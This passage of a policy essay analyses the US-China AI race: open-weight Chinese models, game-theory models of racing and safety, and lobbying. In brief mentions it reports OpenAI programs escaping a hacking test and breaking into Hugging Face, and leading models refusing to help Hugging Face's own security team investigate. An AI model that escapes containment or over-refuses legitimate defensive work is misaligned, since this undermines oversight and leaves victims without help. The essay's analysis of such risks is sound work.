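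Luong calls it an open question whether China chose openness or adapted to necessity. Cheung and Wang call it a "deliberate response to constraints", which is a little of both. The order of events suggests that the companies adapted first, and official support followed once DeepSeek had shown how well openness worked. Kotasthane and colleagues likewise suggest that Beijing may have amplified a trend it didn't start.

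Not all Chinese developers release their main models openly. ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed, and Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who wanted revenue from paid access. Companies that open their models because they are behind may close them if they get ahead, even if Beijing doesn't require it.

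The Chinese companies were mostly making the best of a weak position, so it is hard to argue that they outplanned American labs. Their success can still take customers from those labs, even if it was unplanned.

### Meta's retreat and the Fable 5 suspension

Meta's retreat from open models seems to have been a mistake for the US. In April 2025 Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models but held back the most powerful one, and by the end of the year reports said its next flagship would be closed. According to Luong, Meta was worried that DeepSeek and other Chinese labs were using Llama to catch up. But by then Qwen was already more popular than Llama, so withdrawing did little to slow the Chinese labs and left developers in the US with fewer good American models.

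Meta has since reversed part of this decision. On 10 August 2026 it launched Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). It also promised to release the weights of a version of its stronger Muse Spark, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026).

On 12 June, the US government took the more drastic step of ordering Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier as a general-purpose version of Mythos 5, with the same underlying abilities and more safeguards. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*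 (2026).

The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass the safeguards that stop them from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws, and that if the government recalled every developer's models on these grounds, nearly all new releases would halt.

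Officials let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again in late June, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable came back the next day, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). OpenAI had also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations says the June order was the first time the government had put export controls on a frontier model rather than on the chips used to run it.

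The order showed foreign businesses that an old worry about closed American models was justified. Washington could switch one off within hours, without public evidence and through no fault of the customer. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 four days later, and anyone who downloaded them could keep using them whatever either government did. In the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026), the strategist Jake Sotiriadis says Chinese state media seized on the contrast. He also warns that a country that replaces American models with Chinese ones comes to depend on Chinese training and updates instead.

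The analyst Saif Khan expected the order to make much of the world lean towards Chinese open models "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). In July, Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* said this was already happening. It is hard to tell how much the order contributed, because GLM-5.2 launched the same week and gave customers a separate, good reason to try Chinese models.

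Safeguards on American models can also drive customers away without any order from Washington. In July, two OpenAI programs escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's security team asked leading American models to help investigate, they refused because the work looked too much like hacking. The team used GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, Cain reports. Safeguards that turn away the victim of a break-in are too blunt and should be improved, but this case doesn't show that a lab should release its best model without any.

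The charge of hubris fits Washington better than Anthropic here. The government wants the world to rely on American AI, but it treated foreign customers as if they had no alternative. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, who supports targeted controls on frontier capabilities, argues more generally that broad controls push developers towards Chinese models and hardware.

### Why closed models may still be the better bet

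Yang's 2024 remark is also a good defence of the American labs. If giving away a leading model is irrational, the companies that had the leading models were right to keep them closed. Staying closed also preserves a choice, because a lab can publish an old model whenever it likes but can't withdraw it afterwards.

American labs have benefited financially from their lead. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and its revenue has grown while free models have spread. Download counts also overstate how popular Chinese models are with the public. Luong cites a RAND estimate that American models received 93% of visits to the websites of leading American and Chinese chatbots in August 2025.

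Closed labs could lose most requests to open models and still earn a large share of the money. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) cites an investor who said open models would eventually handle 95% of businesses' requests, leaving perhaps 5% for OpenAI and Anthropic, and a Mozilla executive who said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for routine work. For example, if a business sent 95 requests to an open model at one cent each and the 5 hardest to a closed model at 50 cents each, it would spend 95 cents on the open model and $2.50 on the closed one. The closed lab would handle 5% of the requests and get 72% of the money.

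The closed lab's share of spending shrinks if good open models cost more. In tests by Artificial Analysis, K3 cost about a third as much per task as Fable 5. At that ratio, the same 5 requests would bring the closed lab only about 14% of the spending. American labs can tolerate very cheap models that do only easy work, but a model like K3 is a bigger threat because it can compete for some of the hard work, for which they charge a premium.

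If recursive self-improvement happens, having the best model will be valuable even to a lab with few customers, because the model will help the lab build a better one. Fersht's Android comparison would then be a poor one, since having the best phone does much less to help Apple design a better phone.

### What would show hubris?

A fall in American labs' sales wouldn't prove that they had been arrogant, because reasonable plans can fail. They would have been arrogant if they had ignored good evidence or made plans that could work only if Chinese companies stayed far behind.

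There is some evidence of overconfidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and it released two of them in August 2025, though an arrogant company would have been slow to make that correction. Chan says many people had expected China to need months, or more than a year, to match the abilities of Mythos, and that K3 made this look much closer.

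How long a lead a lab needs depends on how quickly it recovers the cost of developing a model. A lab that spent $1 billion on a model and made $200 million a month from it, after running costs, would need five months to break even. Cain cites Epoch AI research that puts the average Chinese delay at about seven months, with a range of four to 14. If all the customers left as soon as a free model matched the lab's, the lab would be $400 million ahead after a seven-month lead but would have lost $200 million after a four-month one. Real customers don't all leave at once, which gives the lab more time. The charge of hubris would be fair if the lab's accounts showed that it could break even only after a year and it kept raising its spending anyway.

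If wide use makes Chinese models improve faster, the gap between them and the frontier should have narrowed as Qwen spread. Researchers disagree about whether it has, and a founder of Z.ai said in January 2026 that it might not have narrowed at all. A better test would be whether developers stay with Qwen when someone else releases a stronger free model. If they leave as quickly as they left Llama, American labs will have given up much less by staying closed than their critics think.

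## The view that racing leaves both sides less safe

Some philosophers and game theorists think both countries could lose the AI race. This sets them apart from people who think America must win it and people who think America is losing to free Chinese models, who mostly agree that somebody will win. The philosophers and game theorists worry more about superintelligence than about today's products, so their argument applies to the winner-take-all contest that Trump and Bessent describe and has little to do with a price war between Claude and Kimi.

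Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race would expose the United States to three dangers: China could overtake it, the two countries could go to war, or people could lose control of AI.

The danger of being overtaken is the weakest reason not to race, since China could also overtake a United States that held back. It is mainly a warning against complacency, because at most one side can win, and it may not be the United States.

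A race could lead to war in several ways. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, which may tempt a government to let software decide when to launch nuclear missiles. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. AI capabilities are also harder to measure than stocks of missiles or aircraft, so each side could overestimate its own strength and enter a war expecting to win. A government that saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might attack before the rival became unbeatable. Rendall and colleagues admit this last danger may be small for now, because most leaders think of superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centres.

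Losing control of AI would harm the winner of the race as well as the loser. If an American lab builds a superintelligence that pursues goals nobody intended, Americans are no safer from it than anyone else.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains why racing makes this more likely. If a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models and use it for safety work before a more capable one replaces it. Tests are also much less useful if a lab that finds its model is dangerous keeps going for fear of falling behind. Laws and treaties still take about as long to write, so they lag further behind the technology.

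Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so a slowdown would delay their work too. They have a point that solutions would come later, but researchers need to solve a problem before the dangerous model arrives, and a slower pace gives them more time with each model before then.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. But an AI that powerful would probably have improved very fast, which is when its makers are most likely to lose control of it, and rivals would have the strongest reasons to attack before it was finished. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, found that people who expect the winner to dominate the world and people who expect AI to wipe out humanity largely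 agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it. Since both groups already expect more impressive models, building them won't settle the argument.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two governments could accept all of this and still race. The usual explanation is the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the payoffs below to represent the case for racing. Higher numbers are better. A country that races alone gets 4 because it wins without a serious rival.

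| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| US races | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2, when they would each get 3 if both held back. Trust doesn't help, because a US president who was certain that China would hold back would still gain by racing.

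Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the situation is closer to a stag hunt. In this game, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 5, China 5 | US 0, China 3 |
| US races | US 3, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Now each country does best by matching the other. If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by also holding back and only 3 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

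In this game, the United States does better by holding back if it is confident enough that China will too. Let p be the probability that China holds back. The United States' expected payoff is 5p if it holds back and 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, if it races, so it should hold back if p is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoffs are 3p and 2p + 2, so racing is better even if China is certain to hold back.

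Verification works by raising p. Katzke and Futerman conclude that it could be far from perfect and still be good enough, and they expect satellites to spot the huge data centres that a superintelligence project would need. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification would have to be backed by a penalty, because the United States would do better by racing even if it knew China was complying. If sanctions took 2 points from any country that raced alone, its payoff would fall from 4 to 2, less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, and the game would become a stag hunt.

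The second table depends on some generous assumptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because of the risks, and from 4 to 3 for a country that races alone, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. After those changes, a country would still never do worse by racing than by holding back. The game becomes a stag hunt only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, the change a sceptic is least likely to accept. But they could have lowered the payoff for racing alone much further, since a country with no rivals can still lose control of its AI.

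How much trust the United States needs also depends on how bad it would be to hold back alone. If that outcome scored −10 instead of 0, the United States would need to be about 85% sure that China would hold back too. Anyone who agrees with Bessent that nothing would matter after a Chinese victory would choose a score like that, and would need much better verification than Katzke and Futerman have in mind.

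Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, set out the KU Leuven model in which fear of losing control can persuade a country to stop racing. Each country either pauses or accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe in order to go faster, and a safe victory is worth 1. Take two equally matched countries that think losing is worth nothing. With the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the paper illustrates, its formulas give these results:

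| How bad each country thinks losing control would be | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times | Each pauses if it expects the other to |
| More than about 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever they expect |

If the loser could still expect 30% of the winner's payoff, the first threshold would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8. So a promise to share the benefits of AI would also make it easier to agree on a pause.

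### How enmity lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a race to the bottom on AI safety. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

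A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The e stands for "enmity". When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage in capability d and its safety level s. The follower can stay behind, in which case the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower can expect s(1 − e). Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − d. Overtaking is worthwhile if

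s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

A leader whose safety is above d/e therefore gives the follower a reason to overtake. The leader then has to cut its safety slightly to get back in front, the follower cuts again, and this continues until the leader's safety falls to d/e. Safety can't be higher than 1, so the leader ends up at the smaller of 1 and d/e, the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

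With a lead of 0.2, the outcomes are as follows:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff if it stays behind | Follower's payoff if it overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns match in every row, which confirms that the follower has nothing to gain by overtaking.

The technology and the lead are the same in all three rows. The chance of disaster rises from 0 to 80% only because losing matters more to the teams. Even the winner's expected payoff falls, from 1 to 0.2. A government that believes the race is zero-sum will act like a team with high enmity, which can make the race dangerous even if the belief was wrong at first.

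Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same level of enmity, but the calculation above uses only the follower's. If America is ahead, the precautions it can take without losing its lead depend on how much China fears an American victory. American officials who announce that the winner will take everything increase that fear, which puts pressure on their own labs to take fewer precautions.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides similar evidence from human players. Pairs of people played a race that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Players developed less safely when they fell behind. They had far less to lose than a country does, but the result is useful evidence that the pressure to take risks comes from being behind.

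High enmity could still be reasonable. If a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster, Americans would be wrong to pretend otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, which would lower enmity by making it less bad to lose.

### More rivals and better information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together. The paper's formulas put the chance of disaster at 42% with two teams and 67% with five, assuming that enmity is 1, everyone knows everyone's capability, and capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as the safety scale. The effect can reverse if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because then only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

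Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that giving teams more information raises the chance of disaster. With two teams and the same assumptions, that chance is zero if neither team knows its own capability or the other's, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. Knowing where it stands lets a team tell whether taking a risk would change the result and, if it is slightly behind, work out exactly how much safety to give up.

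Today's labs are close to the last case, since public leaderboards rank new models soon after release. But Armstrong and colleagues note that keeping capabilities secret makes it harder to build trust, and two countries can't check that they are both holding back without revealing something about their projects.

### Copying, lasting competition and the cost of safety

The model has a single prize that is won once. In practice, a lab that loses one round can win the next, which should make losing less frightening unless superintelligence ends the contest. The risk of disaster in the model also depends only on the winner's precautions, although a careless lab in second place could cause a disaster too.

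It also leaves out copying, a serious omission now that Chinese labs give their models away. Copying shrinks leads, and a smaller lead means less safety. But if everyone soon has the same technology, coming second matters less, so enmity should fall. If the lead fell from 0.2 to 0.1 while enmity fell from 1 to 0.25, the leader's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. If enmity didn't fall, safety would drop to 0.1. Free models could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether they change what governments and companies expect to lose by coming second.

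In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) presents a newer model of competing labs that includes copying. Three labs race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If the labs follow a common rule on how much computing power they devote to research, it takes 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%. These figures aren't forecasts, since the 18 months and the 75% come from an illustrative scenario.

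Gan finds that the labs would slow to the same pace without a rule if they all published every capability advance immediately. No lab could then get ahead by working faster, and any extra danger from its research would affect its own models as well as everyone else's. In practice, open-weight releases come after a delay, developers keep some of their research private, and the leading American labs publish much less than their Chinese rivals. An American lab can still profit for a few months by being first, so it has a reason to hurry.

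Precautions also may not always slow a team down. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticises the belief that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any safety rule could, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that technological leads disappear within months, that well-designed rules slow companies only a little and can even help them by reducing uncertainty, and that a country without rules is easier to harm.

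The strongest point is that some rules are worth having even if the other side has none. If nobody checks whether an American model can help make a biological weapon, Americans are among the likely victims, whatever China does. The claim that rules need not slow developers down has less support, because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Careful testing of a new AI model takes time, and Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run shows that caution can delay work by weeks.

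### How a race can become self-fulfilling

In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that the United States and China were not yet racing to build AI as capable as people. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear to be racing towards superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, did announce a plan in 2025 to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, but one company's ambitions are weak evidence of a national programme.

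If China isn't racing, American policy could cause it to start. Suppose the two countries are in the stag hunt above and each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will hold back. Both should hold back, because 50% is above the one-third threshold. Then American leaders announce that China is racing and that the United States must win. Chinese leaders lower their estimate to 30% and start to race, which American leaders take as proof that China was racing all along. The two countries end up in a race that neither wanted, even though the payoffs haven't changed.

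Talk of a race can cause one only if the countries would otherwise have been willing to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma they would race whatever anyone said, so people who think China is certain to race have little reason to be careful about what they say.

### If only one side holds back

The best reply to all these arguments is that a country can choose only its own policy. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, the less careful side may take the lead. Holding back alone is the worst outcome in both payoff tables, which is why Amodei wants democracies to slow down only as far as their lead allows.

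Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country can't realistically be certain its rival will race, and that restraint makes the rival less likely to do so. They don't say what a country should do if it were certain. They favour agreements with inspections and sanctions, and are less sure about threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects, which could lead to war. Their argument is reasonable for someone who is unsure whether China will race, but it won't persuade Bessent, who says flatly that China won't pause.

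In the Armstrong model, suppose the leader has an advantage of 0.2 and commits to total safety whatever happens. The follower can now win with a safety level just below 0.8, and has no reason to cut further because the leader won't respond. The chance of disaster is about 20%. If enmity is 0.4, the leader gives up victory but still has an expected payoff of 0.48, only slightly less than the 0.5 it would have had by joining the race to the bottom and facing a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity is 1, however, the leader gets nothing from the follower's success and would have done better by racing, which has an expected payoff of 0.2.

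That result assumes the follower is as careful as its position in the race allows. A real follower might be careless for other reasons, such as knowing less about how to control its AI, which is one of Amodei's fears about Chinese projects. In Gan's model, too, restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab, because the others slow down only partly.

Aschenbrenner's solution is for America to race for a lead large enough to leave time for safety work. The Armstrong formula partly supports him, since doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety until it reaches 1. But if the larger lead frightens China enough to double its enmity too, the leader is no safer. Rendall and colleagues add that his plan requires America to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then to persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. It also requires an American government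 that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

They are more hopeful about sharing safety research, which one country can do without waiting for an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent people from using nuclear weapons without authorisation, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Sharing is harder when a method for controlling AI also makes the AI more useful, because the rival then becomes stronger as well as safer.

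## The view that there is no single race, and that the story serves companies

People who deny that there is a single AI race usually make two claims. The first is that the United States and China want different things from AI, so one can succeed without the other losing. The second is that American companies talk about a race because they profit from doing so. Either claim could be true without the other, since lobbyists could exploit a real race, and Washington could misjudge China's aims even if nobody lobbied it.

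### Two powers, ahead in different things

In QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay from Foreign Affairs, former Pentagon official Colin Kahl argues that there is no single race. He distinguishes between building the best models, controlling chips and data centres, spreading technology abroad, and putting AI into robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. He expects an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which American companies sell the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper, slightly weaker models and build AI into machines.

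*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 countries and their partners at each layer of the AI industry. Its ratings fit Kahl's description well.

| Layer | Who is ahead |
|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China, by a lot |
| Connected devices | China, by a lot |
| Energy | China |
| AI models | Neither |
| Networks | G7 and partners, slightly |
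| Chips | G7 and partners, by a lot |
| Cloud computing | G7 and partners, by a lot |
| Apps and services | G7 and partners, by a lot |

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan says Chinese companies mostly compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products, such as robotaxis, humanoid robots and a ByteDance phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself. One way to make a model more efficient is to store its parameters less precisely. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits each. They would take up 5.6 terabytes in the common 16-bit format.

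Efficiency is hard to treat as a separate race, though, because a lab that learns to do the same work with half the chips can use the other half to train a better model. Adoption and robotics are better examples of contests that a country could win without the best model.

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has spent 35 years building American companies' businesses in China, goes further than Chan. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society, he argues that models are becoming commodities, products so alike that buyers choose mainly on price. In 2025 the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month. Early in 2026, several new Chinese models scored within a few percent of the best American ones and cost about a tenth as much. If this continues, the countries that use AI best will gain the most.

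Anthropic told investors about this danger in its prospectus, writing that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Yet over 80% of the company's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. People who buy a commodity don't usually insist on the newest version, so it may be that only older models are becoming commodities.

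Graylin also compares the situation to a stag hunt in which the United States pursues the stag (superintelligence) alone while China collects hares (practical uses of AI). In a stag hunt, a lone hunter can never catch the stag, so the comparison fails if one country can build superintelligence by itself. His argument works only if, as he believes, there is no finish line and any lead is temporary.

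The contest is different for countries other than the US and China. The Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) argues that these countries can get AI good enough for their needs without training frontier models, as long as open models keep catching up to the frontier within months.

### Is the real race between open and closed models?

Graylin and the newsletter writer Grace Shao say the "true race" is between open and closed models rather than between countries (Shao and Graylin, 2026, *Has the AI race shifted*). On this view, a start-up in Ohio that runs DeepSeek on an American host has more in common with DeepSeek than with OpenAI, because the start-up and DeepSeek both gain if intelligence becomes cheap. They argue that a ban on open-weight models would make American businesses pay a premium that foreign competitors avoid, and that its only purpose may be to protect the closed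 labs.

The split between open and closed models explains the commercial fight better than the national framing does. Meta and Nvidia are American companies that want open models to succeed, and Alibaba is a Chinese company with a closed flagship. But companies switch between open and closed strategies. Moonshot's founder thought giving away a leading model was irrational until Moonshot fell behind, and Meta has gone from open to closed and partly back in under two years.

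Open and closed models also depend on each other. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be about twice as far behind without American models to learn from, which implies that open models need somebody to pay for frontier development. If open models took all the revenue, their developers would have to pay for that work themselves. Shao and Graylin's proposal to treat civilian AI as a global public good would therefore need funding, as lighthouses and vaccines do.

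### Do Chinese leaders want superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thinks the only competitors in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work, are American. He writes in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that China's strategy puts long-term development first. In an earlier paper, which Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that the race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and that the real competitors are mostly American companies.

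China's published plans support his view. Its main national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, as the journalist Yi-Ling Liu reports in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only in a pledge to "explore development paths" towards it. China's economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed the balance of power even though no country won a race for them.

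Beijing's behaviour is better evidence than its documents, since a government would hardly publish plans for a secret project. Beijing hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one large effort. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes a national computing network that pools data centres so that companies can rent idle capacity. When Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, its second most powerful chip, Beijing restricted imports to protect Chinese chip makers. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought it would decide everything, would probably have bought as many H200s as it could. The restrictions might well be the choice of a government that expected a contest lasting decades.

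Some Chinese companies do want AGI. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving it, and Liu adds Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu. Liu notes that Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI, but Zhipu may want to do much more than it can afford. Liu also cites Chinese scientists who doubt that making language models larger will lead to AGI. One of them, Zhu Songchun, thinks AI must learn by acting in the physical world. But Zhu directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, so he disagrees with American labs about how to reach AGI rather than whether to pursue it.

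The evidence suggests that some Chinese companies would build superintelligence if they could, and that their government has not started a crash programme to help them. But most of this evidence dates from before AI progress sped up in the summer of 2026, and the government could change its policy. Graylin concedes that Beijing can direct private companies when it thinks vital national interests are at stake. The government has already pushed leading labs to make their models work on Chinese chips before release.

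The United States has not behaved consistently like a country in a race either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. US companies are more single-minded. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. This kind of race between companies would continue even if China stopped developing AI.

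### How different goals can still collide

Two countries with different goals may still need the same things. A Chinese company needs chips whether it wants to inspect car doors with AI or build superintelligence. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, according to Kahl. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, calls computing power China's "principal chokepoint" and wants export controls to keep it that way. Whatever the US government intends, those controls also hurt the company that wants to inspect car doors.

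China can retaliate because it dominates the raw materials. The Rhodium Group, the research firm behind the layer-by-layer comparison, warns that each round of American controls gives a "cornered" China more reason to look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. A crisis there would quickly hurt American labs. Anthropic lists its dependence on chips made in Taiwan among the risks to its business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. So Kahl's two powers could end up in a serious conflict even though neither was trying to reach superintelligence first.

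Cyberattacks don't require a shared goal. Anthropic says that in September 2025 it caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 targets around the world. A few of the attempts succeeded.

The US and Chinese governments both want other countries to adopt their technology. Osaji argues that China is pursuing dominance through adoption, and cites a 2024 foreign ministry programme to share open-weight models and expertise with developing countries. Sacks has said that winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". If a ministry in Kenya builds its services on Qwen, China gains a user that the US wanted. "Different races" therefore describes this contest poorly, even though the contest has little to do with superintelligence.

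### How companies have used the race in Washington

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the most detailed research on who promotes the race story. It traces how technology companies used the story to seek policies such as export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Liu's article for Transformer gives much of the evidence, including newspaper advertisements, testimony to Congress, industry papers, responses to government consultations and political spending.

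By this account, American fears rose sharply in 2017, when China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. Others soon used the same argument for different purposes.

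| Who | What they wanted | How China came into it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Freedom to develop technologies such as facial recognition | American companies would fall behind Chinese ones |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a military contractor | More Pentagon spending on AI | China was spending three times as much |
| The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Defeat of a Californian bill requiring safety tests | The bill would "let China take the lead" |
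| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster data-centre building and looser copyright rules | China came up in every proposal, over 30 times in all |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first |
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell chips abroad | America wins by sharing its technology |

In the last two rows, Anthropic and Nvidia start from the same rivalry and reach opposite conclusions about chips, and each conclusion suits the company that reached it. People now cite beating China as a reason for almost any policy, so a politician who hears it learns very little about whether the policy is good. The fit between each company's conclusion and its interests doesn't prove that either is insincere, because honest people also disagree about export controls, and an engineer who believes in a technology may well choose to work for the company that sells it.

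It is harder to show that the lobbying changed policy. Marc Andreessen has said that Washington policymakers who favour regulation change their tone when he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. Hashim told the same outlet that experienced lobbyists keep using the argument "because it works". Both remarks are plausible and come from well-placed people, but lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence. Wang's company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, but the Pentagon had other reasons to want AI.

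The claim that Americans invented the race almost by themselves is also too strong. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek. (Shuxian Liu is not the Liu of the lobbying research.) Xinhua celebrated R1 for putting China in the lead, with America following. DeepSeek had trained R1 on chips that Nvidia weakened to comply with export rules, and each government saw the model's success as new evidence for what it already wanted to do. American officials took it as a sign that the controls had gaps and should be tighter, while Xinhua took it as proof that controls could not stop China.

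### Warnings from companies with shares to sell

The accusation became sharper in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic was warning about Chinese models while preparing to sell shares. On 18 November it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). By the end of the next day, the market valued the company at around $2 trillion, including shares promised to staff (*Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom*, 2026). A 5% fall in that value from fear of free Chinese models would have cost the owners about $100 billion.

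In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), the writer and activist Cory Doctorow argues that commercial motives explain the labs' sudden interest in slowing down. Because customers can switch chatbots almost for free, each lab has to keep paying for a better model, only to lose its customers when a rival does the same. An agreement to stop competing would end this, but antitrust law forbids one, and Chinese open-weight models would fill the gap anyway. Fear of superintelligence could persuade the government to solve both problems by letting the labs cooperate and protecting them from Chinese competitors.

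Doctorow is right about the incentive, but his claim that the labs lose money on every new customer is out of date. The month after he wrote it, Anthropic reported an operating profit of nearly $1 billion for April to June, on sales of $11.6 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. A profitable company has less need of a rescue, though it still has plenty to gain from weaker competition.

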